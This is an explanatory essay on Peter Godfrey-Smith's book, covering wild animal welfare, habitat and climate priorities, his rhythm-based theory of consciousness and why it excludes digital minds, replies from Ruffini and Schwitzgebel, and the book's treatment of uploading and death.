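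Godfrey-Smith first replies that writers on wild animal suffering underrate the good parts of wild lives. He thinks some of them dwell almost obsessively on predation and forget that the same animals lie in the sun and have companions. On a recent trip to central Australia, he spent nearly all his time beside thousands of wild budgerigars. They seemed to him to be "having a fantastic time", racing about and yelling at each other all day. They even perched near kites' nests, apparently because they could easily outfly the kites.

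He cites *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), in which Heather Browning and Walter Veit question the usual evidence that suffering dominates wild lives. One of their arguments, as Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* summarises it, is that many predators kill fairly quickly, and that an injured animal may go into a state of shock that numbs pain and so helps it to escape. Browning and Veit offer this cheerful picture mainly to challenge the assumption that suffering dominates. They want researchers to develop ways of measuring welfare in the wild, and say that until then people can only trade intuitions, which can go either way. Godfrey-Smith's view of budgerigars is an intuition of this kind, though he bases it on many hours of watching them.

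Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution probably limits how much bad experience there is in nature, but not by much. Pain should help an animal avoid harm, and in a species where it never did any good, we might expect it to fade over the generations. But pain could be useful and still be extremely common.

Godfrey-Smith also points out that an animal saved from a predator still dies of something, which McMahan accepts. Godfrey-Smith adds that the later death may be worse, and says he would prefer being eaten by a crocodile or a shark to many deaths from disease. This is a good reply to anyone who counts each prevented kill as a clear gain. But a rescued animal also gets extra time alive, and if wild lives are as good as Godfrey-Smith suspects, that time is worth something. Reformers therefore have to compare the two deaths and count the life between them, and some interventions might still be justified.

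Another objection to intervening is that humans would probably do it badly. Lori Gruen, a philosopher who writes on animal ethics, raised this objection against McMahan in *Ethics and Animals*. Godfrey-Smith agrees with her, but in the book he doesn't want his whole case to depend on a practical difficulty that people might one day overcome. He gave it more weight in the interview, where he said that deliberate introductions of animals into Australia had seemed sensible at the time and had pretty much always been mistakes. A notorious example is the cane toad, which officials released in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toad did little to control the beetles, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat it.

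Interventions in nature do not always go wrong. In the 1920s Australian scientists brought in a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, and it cleared the cactus from huge areas of farmland. But they chose a specialised insect for one narrow job, whereas ending predation would mean changing how a whole community of species lives. Even supporters of helping wild animals are cautious about this. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes such management as a new idea with little historical data behind it, and warns that interventions may have unforeseen indirect effects. The organisation is therefore concentrating on basic research into what wild animals' lives are like.

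### Why not add up the hours?

Godfrey-Smith came to doubt that we can settle the matter, even in principle, by scoring each hour of an animal's life by how good or bad it feels and adding up the scores to see whether the total is above zero. His doubt applies at least to mammals, birds and other animals with complex nervous systems. When he began the chapter, he expected this method to be difficult only in practice.

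He bases this on how we judge human lives. A person may struggle for years, achieve something, and say at the end that they wouldn't change a thing. We don't correct them by pointing out that the bad hours outnumbered the good ones.

Suppose a bird spends ten hours fighting rivals and going hungry, scored at −2 an hour, six hours feeding and resting, at +1, and two hours with its chicks as they leave the nest, at +4. The total is −20 + 6 + 8 = −6, so by hourly accounting the bird would have been better off without the episode. A second bird has the same scores and the same total, but its chicks died and its two best hours came from a lucky find of food. If you think things went better for the bird that raised its chicks, and perhaps well enough to make the struggle worthwhile, you are judging by something other than the total.

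A defender of accounting could say that the scores were wrong. If the two hours with the chicks score +8, the total rises to +2. But if those hours felt no better than the other bird's lucky meal, the new score no longer measures how they felt. This is also awkward for Godfrey-Smith, whose welfarism concerns how a life goes *as the animal experiences it*. If the successful bird feels its success as the end of a struggle, the defender can include that feeling in the score. Otherwise, the bird's life goes better in some way that it never experiences. Godfrey-Smith doesn't resolve this in the interview.

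His own example is a pair of birds near his home, apparently cockatoos, that nested in a tree hollow. They fought off two aggressive parrots of another species and raised their young against the odds. The same pair had probably fought other birds to get the hollow, though he isn't certain of the identification. Their success seemed to him so complete that adding up difficult and less difficult hours would miss what had happened.

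For the human case, he refers to J. David Velleman's "Well-Being and Time" (1991). Velleman compares a life that begins badly and improves with one that begins well and declines. Most people think the improving life is better, even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being. Velleman thinks this is because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, as when someone learns from a misfortune and builds on it.

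Velleman did not extend this to animals, however. He thought that a cow cannot care about how its life goes over time, so its good and bad moments don't combine into anything better or worse for the cow. Godfrey-Smith needs this to be false of at least some animals. He cites a 2021 study by Alex Schnell and colleagues in which cuttlefish passed up an immediate meal and waited, in some cases for about two minutes, for shrimp, which they preferred. So some animals can put up with a worse present for a better future, but this requires much less than seeing a breeding season as a struggle that ended well.

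The argument also leaves out many animals. A fish larva that dies on its first day has no later success to make up for any suffering, and neither do most of its thousands of siblings. Godfrey-Smith says he doesn't know how far to extend the idea beyond animals with complex brains. If insects and newly hatched fish feel anything, they make up most of the problem, and he has to rely on his other replies for them.

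### Kinship and gratitude

In a passage that Undark quotes, Godfrey-Smith gives a positive reason for keeping wild nature going, which is "our material continuity and kinship with the rest of life on Earth". Humans are one branch of an evolutionary tree that also produced cockatoos and budgerigars, and our choices can now affect the whole tree. He calls evolution a "creative engine" and, in lines that Vlieger quotes, sees "a kind of ingratitude" in letting animal life dwindle after it gave rise to us.

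Godfrey-Smith prefers this to a debate over rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan held that a wolf violates no rights when it kills a sheep, because a wolf is not a moral agent. Godfrey-Smith doubts that sorting out who has which rights is a good way to think about wolves and sheep. He admitted to Writer's Voice that his alternative was "somewhat vague and difficult". When the interviewer compared it to the Native American phrase "all our relations", he agreed with the sentiment but said he had kept such ideas out of the book's argument, because Indigenous beliefs come as a large package and he didn't want to pick out the part that suited him.

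Gratitude is a strange attitude to take to natural selection, which has no intentions. Perhaps it is closer to the feeling that it would be wrong to squander a valuable inheritance one did nothing to earn. That would be a reason to keep the tree of life flourishing, but it is less clearly a reason to accept a particular animal's suffering, because that animal may get nothing from the richness of the whole. Godfrey-Smith wouldn't let benefits to others make up for a farm animal's bad life. He admits that his thinking about the whole tree is quite far from the standard options in moral philosophy.

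### Rodriguez's objections

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez was more inclined than Godfrey-Smith to intervene. She suspected that people reinterpret their suffering afterwards because it helps them cope, and that their accounts may not reflect how good or bad their experiences were. She has had depression, and although she can see her hardships as a source of growth, she wouldn't wish them on a child.

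Godfrey-Smith replied that the bad parts remain bad. He claimed only that a short period of great significance can outweigh a long difficult one, particularly when the difficulty was part of trying to do something hard. He granted that this does little for depression, which makes it harder to pursue the achievements that might have made up for it. He asked whether she would want a child's life to have lower highs and milder lows, like compressed sound in a recording. She said she would accept some of that, but would rather remove the lows and leave the highs alone.

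She suggested starting with the most painful diseases in wild animals, and he softened his position. He thought disease was different from predation and the overproduction of young, which philosophers mostly discuss. A hunted animal can struggle and win, but a virus mostly just weakens it. He said that if people found a way to reduce viral disease among humans and could easily extend it to wild animals, that was "not a bad idea".

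Rodriguez also imagined being a soul about to enter the world, as either a human or a random wild animal. She would choose to be human, and this made her more comfortable with humans expanding and displacing wild nature. It seemed "a bit rich" to her to preserve the present balance out of gratitude if some wild animals would swap places with us. Godfrey-Smith thought he too would choose to be a person living now over a random wild mammal, but he wasn't sure whether this showed more than fondness for the life he knows.

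Godfrey-Smith could also have pointed out that his reincarnation test compares an animal's life with no life at all, whereas Rodriguez compares it with a human life. Someone might prefer being human to being a budgerigar and still much prefer being a budgerigar to not existing. Rodriguez's choice therefore doesn't show that wild lives are bad, though it might still matter where people and animals compete for the same land.

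He made his largest concession when she asked what he would do if research showed that wild lives were terrible. He said that people might then reasonably thank evolution for getting us this far and decide that wild nature would be better "radically transformed and curtailed". So whether gratitude is reason enough to protect wild nature depends on what wild lives are like. But he didn't say how bad they would have to be, and his objection to adding up hours makes a threshold hard to set. The clearest evidence would probably concern animals whose lives are too short or simple to contain anything that redeems them.

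### Habitat and climate

In practice Godfrey-Smith is more worried that wild nature will disappear than that it will go on as it is. In his notes he cites a 2019 study by Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues, who found that North America had lost nearly three billion birds since 1970. About 7,000 cheetahs and a little over 1,000 mountain gorillas remain.

Counting animals can make wild nature look healthier than it is. Wild mammals outnumber livestock by about eighteen to one, according to a 2023 paper by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues that Godfrey-Smith cites, but most of them are very small. The ratio changes sharply if you count only mammals heavier than a kilogram. By mass, livestock outweigh all wild mammals by roughly fourteen to one, according to the 2018 study by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo that Godfrey-Smith uses for his biomass comparisons. For birds, he gives figures of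 50 to 100 billion in the wild and about 25 billion on farms. The numbers also matter for Rodriguez's thought experiment, because a soul that came back as a random wild mammal would probably be something like a mouse or a bat.

Godfrey-Smith told Write On! Radio that he wants a "partial reweighting" of environmental priorities. He thinks climate change should remain a priority, but that it now crowds out concern about deforestation, pollution and the loss of species. He treats the problems as separable. People could cut emissions and still clear forests. They could also neglect emissions but create reserves large enough for animals to move around in as the climate changed, though he doesn't recommend this.

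Part of his reason is that local protection works. Cutting emissions takes global coordination and, he expects, further advances in technology, whereas a single city or state can save a species whatever its neighbours do. New York Harbor was once an open sewer and now teems with life after the Clean Water Act of 1972. In the 1960s a small group of campaigners helped save the Great Barrier Reef from mining and drilling.

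The reef also shows the limits of the argument. Campaigners could keep drilling away from it, but no local authority can stop the sea from warming, and marine heatwaves have repeatedly bleached large parts of the reef since 2016. For corals, at least, the two problems are now hard to separate. Godfrey-Smith's case is stronger for forests and rivers, where logging and sewage do much of the damage and local laws can stop them.

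He also objects to doomsday language, such as talk of "global boiling" or an uninhabitable Earth. He told Writer's Voice that when the planet was five degrees Celsius warmer than now, it was not a hellscape, and the great apes were diverging from other primates. In the book, he calls it an exaggeration to equate present losses with past mass extinctions. He also points out that the Earth has recently become a little greener, partly because of planting and farming in China and India and partly because extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow.

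The danger he sees is that changes may come too fast for species and societies to adapt, and he says he doesn't want to play this down. He regards moving as part of the solution for people, but acknowledges what they lose when they leave a home or a community breaks up. The distant past offers limited reassurance, because the apes that lived in that warmer world had no coastal cities or crops.

Reviewers have said little about these remarks. Vlieger agreed that climate change dominates environmental debate, but did not discuss the complaint about doomsday language. Murgatroyd made a broader criticism in *Capitalism and the planet*, a review for the British socialist newspaper the Morning Star. He was disappointed that the book did not properly address how human consciousness relates to nature, and the review's headline was about the need for an analysis of capitalism. Such an analysis matters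 for habitat as much as for climate, because people usually clear forests for money, and a local reserve will last only if it can withstand that pressure.

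## What does the book say about artificial minds, uploading and death?

Godfrey-Smith judges how humans treat animals by how the animals' lives feel to them, so he needs a view about which things feel anything. The view he gives in chapter 6, "Consciousness", excludes ordinary computers. It also leads him to doubt, in the final chapter, that anyone will escape death by moving into a machine.

### Spikes and rhythms

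The brain has two kinds of electrical activity. The familiar kind is the firing, or spiking, of single neurons. When a neuron fires, it releases chemicals across tiny gaps, making other neurons more or less likely to fire. Together, neurons form a huge network of point-to-point signals. The other kind is slower and more diffuse. Charged particles move rhythmically back and forth across cell membranes, and these movements synchronize over large parts of the brain. An EEG detects the resulting oscillations from outside the skull. Neuron firing affects these oscillations, which also affect when neurons fire.

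When Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Godfrey-Smith whether the oscillations simply result from neurons firing, he said that this is controversial, but that most of the rhythmic activity seems to stay below the level that makes a neuron fire. This matters because if the rhythms were just the combined effect of neurons firing, reproducing the firing would reproduce the rhythms too.

Godfrey-Smith draws on earlier work for the idea that the rhythms matter to consciousness. Around 1990, Francis Crick and neuroscientists including Christof Koch and Wolf Singer proposed that fast "gamma" oscillations bind the features of what we see, such as an object's colour and shape. Godfrey-Smith takes from them the broader idea that large-scale rhythms help to unify experience into a single point of view. Different rhythms also accompany sleep, waking, anaesthesia and focused attention.

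Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products. Cells may oscillate naturally, and oscillators tend to synchronise, as pendulum clocks do. On this view, Godfrey-Smith writes in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), the rhythms are like the hum of an old computer. The rhythms might instead keep brain activity under control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels. He admits that the gamma hypothesis is very controversial, and told Writer's Voice that his own view was a bet.

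He also has a more speculative argument from everyday life. At any moment, your experience includes what you are attending to, along with your mood, your energy, background sounds and how your body feels. He calls the total an "experiential profile". A brain full of spontaneous rhythms, which many influences can alter at once, seems to him the right kind of system to explain this. The match is suggestive, but many influences can also alter the state of a network without such rhythms at once, so the match doesn't show that the rhythms are what matters.

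The philosopher Ned Block, who also thinks biology may matter to consciousness, objected by asking Godfrey-Smith why electric lights have no obvious effects on experience, given that they flicker at many frequencies and might disturb the brain's rhythms. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), a talk for a New York University programme, Godfrey-Smith called this a good question but didn't answer it. He could have mentioned that strobe lights, at around ten flashes a second, make many people see colours and moving patterns. But a strobe also changes which neurons fire, so the brain's rhythms may not be what causes the effect.

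Godfrey-Smith's doubts about plants rest mainly on their lack of a nervous system, and he partly resists the idea that being alive makes the difference. The neuroscientist Anil Seth puts more weight on life itself, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Godfrey-Smith was perhaps closer to this view in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, where he argued that biological features associated with life help explain subjective experience. Both are biological naturalists, who think the biological details of living nervous systems may matter to whether a system is conscious. They reject substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

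### What a program leaves out

A computer can run something like the brain's network, because one part of a machine really can switch another part on or off. But a program can only simulate the brain's rhythms. The machine calculates how charged particles would move to and fro, while its own circuits behave much as they do when running a spreadsheet. Godfrey-Smith thinks the rhythms have to be physically present, so a better program on the same hardware would not help.

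In the 2023 talk, he said that a conscious system also needs a point of view, which animals get from sensing, acting and the processing that links the two. He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lacked both a point of view and the rhythms. A robot with good senses comes closer to having a point of view, but the physical nature of its controller still leaves doubt about whether it could be conscious.

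The best-known argument against him is a thought experiment, probably first proposed by Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980 and developed by David Chalmers in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so you go on talking and behaving as before. It would be odd if your experience faded while you reported that nothing had changed. So it presumably doesn't fade, and the silicon brain you end up with is conscious.

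People usually imagine each device as a relay that adds up incoming signals and either fires or doesn't. Godfrey-Smith objects that a brain made of such relays would lose its large-scale oscillations, and since these influence firing, it would also start to work differently. The story therefore goes wrong even if we leave open whether experience fades.

A better device might imitate the leakage of ions and its effects on neighbouring cells. Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule out building one, but he denies that it would do *exactly* what a neuron does. One process might take a millisecond longer, or two might drift slightly out of step. Similarity of function comes in degrees, and small differences would add up over a whole brain.

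Chalmers replied that brains are noisy. If a neuron takes anywhere from ten to twelve milliseconds to respond, a chip that takes eleven does what the neuron might have done anyway, so it is as good as the neuron. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons change as they work, so comparing single responses misses effects that build up over time. This shows that an exact duplicate is much harder to make than the story assumes, though perhaps a chip could learn to change in similar ways. He accepts that defeating the argument only reopens the question of whether biology matters.

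His objection has persuaded some philosophers who think consciousness can exist in other materials. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel agree that probably only another biological neuron could do everything a neuron does. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel adds that the patient's reassuring reports prove little, since the devices would produce the same words whether or not experience continued.

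### The machines he does not rule out

Godfrey-Smith told 80,000 Hours, "I don't think there will ever be digital minds," meaning minds that run on ordinary computer hardware given the right program. He does not rule out a wholly artificial mind in a machine whose hardware combines network signalling with large-scale rhythms. He wrote in 2026 that the nodes of such a machine would need something resembling cell membranes, and that the size and shape of its parts would affect its rhythms. Such a machine would resemble a living brain more than any present computer does, even if it were not alive.

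Godfrey-Smith thinks computers can be complicated and have a kind of intelligence without feeling anything. Nervous systems may make a rather fine-grained difference to thinking but a large difference to feeling.

After discussing computers, Godfrey-Smith turns to brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue that scientists grow in the laboratory. His notes cite a 2021 study by Ranmal Samarasinghe and colleagues that identified neural oscillations in human brain organoids. Unlike computers, organoids would not need new hardware to have such rhythms, because their neurons already produce them. An organoid without senses or a body still lacks a point of view, so it is roughly the reverse of a robot, which may sense and act but has the wrong kind of controller. In 2023 he warned that organoids and hybrids of neural tissue and machinery might pose practical problems quite soon.

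About a year before the book came out, Godfrey-Smith found himself telling a conference audience that his argument was an invitation to design new kinds of computer. The next morning he wondered whether that was a good idea. The first artificial beings with feelings would probably be clumsy efforts, and people would control them completely. Factory farming is not an encouraging precedent. He told Rodriguez that if he were a disembodied spirit, he would not want to come to Earth as an early attempt at artificial sentience.

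He therefore suggests that a barrier between intelligence and feeling might be a good thing, because it would let people build intelligent machines without worrying about making them suffer. But he is only betting that the barrier exists. If he is wrong, people who relied on it could mistreat enormous numbers of sentient systems. Schwitzgebel expects people to manufacture thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows who is right.

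### Flies and memory tests

Godfrey-Smith restated his view in March 2026 in the online magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas. Much of the new argument concerns insects. Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020) recorded electrical activity in the central complex, a part of the fruit fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions (*Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*). Each fly was tethered inside a wraparound screen, and the researchers took an attempt to walk towards an object as a sign that the fly was attending to it (Queensland Brain Institute, *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep*, 2020).

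The objects flickered at different rates, so the researchers could identify each one in the fly's brain activity. When a large and a small object appeared together, the brain normally followed the flicker of the large one. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit, associating reward with the small object, and the flies became more likely to attend to it. The brain's "beta" oscillations, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronized with the flicker of whichever object the fly was attending to. Human brains use a similar range when they attend to things, though a fly's brain has only about 200,000 neurons.

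Godfrey-Smith himself recognizes the weakness here. The researchers manipulated the reward circuit and saw the oscillations change, but they did not manipulate the oscillations to see whether attention changed. Attention also does not establish that an animal feels anything. The review *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* takes similar recordings as a hint that flies may experience objects, but calls for further studies on whether the activity reflects only automatic sorting.

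For more direct evidence, Godfrey-Smith cites work on people in which researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to bring a particular slow brain oscillation into closer synchrony, and the participants did better at memory tasks. This suggests that the rhythm has an effect, which counts against comparing it to a computer's hum. But a rhythm could improve memory without affecting whether remembering feels like anything.

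Similar rhythms occur in bees and octopuses, and in a simple form even in jellyfish-like animals, which have no brain and are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith grants this could mean that nervous systems just oscillate. But he is surprised that the rhythms also vary with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in flies, bees and octopuses, much as they do in humans. This is good evidence of a widespread link, though someone who regards rhythms as by-products would also expect it if waking and attending change what neurons do in all these animals.

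### Is an oscillation a computation?

The magazine ran the essay as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with an introduction suggesting that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith claims less in the essay itself, and leaves open the possibility that unfamiliar artificial hardware could be conscious. Giulio Ruffini, who studies consciousness using the mathematics of information, replied to the title in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*. He thinks the whole dispute rests on an ambiguity.

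On Ruffini's definition, one physical system computes another if simplified descriptions of the two change over time in exactly the same way. For example, a pendulum clock and a digital watch, each described only by the minute it shows, pass through the same sequence, so each computes the other. Every physical system computes something in this sense, including brains. Ruffini adds that oscillations are the synchronised firing of billions of neurons, described at a coarser scale, and that brains use them to work out how far off their predictions were. On this definition, denying that consciousness is computation would mean denying that it is a physical process, which Godfrey-Smith does not want to do.

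Godfrey-Smith could accept the definition and keep his view. The watch computes the clock without having any part that oscillates. If feeling depends on something in the brain that oscillates, a machine could match the brain under a simplified description and still lack what feeling requires. He made the same complaint about neuron replacement, that people treat a coarse match as a complete one. Ruffini himself accepts that a system's material limits which computations it can perform, how fast they run and how they connect with its surroundings.

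Ruffini treats the brain's rhythms as the large-scale appearance of neurons firing, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks they are partly distinct from the firing. Experiments could show which view is nearer the truth. Ruffini also associates experience with systems that model the world, prefer some states to others and plan by comparing possible actions, all of which an ordinary computer might do.

### Frogs and aliens

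Schwitzgebel's criticism is harder to answer with a definition. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) he distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, computers can never match some broad ability or kind of organisation that consciousness requires. In the second, they might match every such ability and kind of organisation and still feel nothing, because they lack the right low-level processes. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first.

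Anyone who holds the first version has to name the ability, show that consciousness requires it and show that computers can't have it. Schwitzgebel thinks this will be difficult. If frogs are conscious, then on this version no computer could ever match a frog, and although machines are still poor at moving around a complex world, they are improving. The problem with the second version is that we would expect consciousness to serve some important psychological function, but on this version every such function is performed without it.

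In March 2026 Godfrey-Smith wrote that biological naturalists need not hold that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and only one be conscious. As he put it, they claim that what a system is made of affects what it does, in ways that matter to having a mind. That sounds like the first version, but he also thinks computers can be intelligent without feeling. If an ordinary computer ran a robot frog that hunted, escaped and learned about as well as a real one, he would presumably still doubt that the robot felt anything. That would put him closer to the second version than Schwitzgebel suggests.

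His best answer is probably that the two frogs do the same jobs in different ways. In the real frog, rhythms that span the brain help to direct attention, while the robot selects its targets by some other method. On this view, feeling depends on the method rather than the result. This answer is coherent, and it gives consciousness a function in animals. But the evidence so far links the rhythms to attention much more firmly than to feeling.

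Pober and Schwitzgebel also argue from alien life. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over its lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which still gives a thousand civilisations. Some of these species would probably have a chemistry quite unlike ours, and we would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures built like us were conscious.

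Godfrey-Smith can agree with most of this. He said in 2023 that a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive, or be made of the same materials as us. The activity is what matters to him, and an alien with strange molecules could still have a signalling network and large-scale rhythms. The argument would count against his view only if some aliens planned and cooperated as well as we do without anything like those rhythms. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober would assume that present chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel prefers to leave the question open.

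### Uploading and death

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is very unlikely to work, for the reasons he gives about digital minds. A program that reproduced your memories and manner of speaking would lack much of what probably makes your brain conscious. He is less willing to rule out that someone will eventually build brain-like machines and copy people into them.

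The last chapter, "Seamount", is partly about how to think of death if there is no such escape. Godfrey-Smith discusses Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a continuing self amounts to less than we suppose. In Parfit's view, memories, intentions and character connect you to your future self, and these connections weaken with time. There is no deeper truth about whether the person alive in forty years is really you. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. After he adopted this view, the walls vanished and other people seemed closer.

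Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would be there in an upload to have the memories. Parfit's theory might seem to support uploading as a way to survive, but it does not resolve this doubt. In one of Parfit's thought experiments, a machine destroys your body and builds a replica on Mars, and he held that this is about as good as ordinary survival. That replica, unlike an upload, has a living brain.

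Thomas Nagel disagreed with Parfit in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He suspected that you are whatever underlies your mental life, most likely your brain, so a replica would be someone else. He was also not reconciled to death. He would always choose living another week over dying in five minutes, and he concluded, by a version of mathematical induction, that he would be glad to live forever. If you would want another week at the end of every week, you would never reach a week when you were willing to stop.

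Godfrey-Smith considers a reply that draws on Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her forty-two for three hundred years. Everything has become cold and dull to her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone who kept the same character would eventually run out of things that made life worth continuing. If your character changed enough to prevent this, it would be unclear why the later life should matter to you now. Nagel wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored than he was. Nagel's induction fails if a week eventually comes when you would not want another, but a person who dies at eighty with plans unfinished has not reached that week, and Williams himself thought such a death was usually a misfortune.

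Godfrey-Smith told 80,000 Hours that he basically agrees with Parfit but wants to add something more positive. The material in our bodies came from other systems and will pass into others, through processes that have connected living things throughout their history. He also thinks of each person as filling a slot that someone else can fill later. In the chapter he discusses Walt Whitman's 1865 poem about the dead of the Civil War, in which the "Mother of All" asks the earth to absorb her sons and give them back centuries later. He likes life and doesn't expect to welcome death. He rejected Rodriguez's word "desirable" and said only that, looking at the whole, it is fine to pass in and out of existence.

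Recycling seems the weaker part of his case. Our bodies exchange matter with the world throughout our lives, and the atoms that outlast us carry none of our experience. The idea of slots gives a better reason to accept death, since there would be less room for new people if nobody died. Rodriguez pointed out that the number of slots may not be fixed, because birth rates are falling. The idea is also close to the replaceability argument, which Godfrey-Smith set aside when he discussed farming, because in both a new life makes up for the end of another. He could reply that he is describing an attitude people can take to their own deaths, and that this attitude doesn't justify killing.
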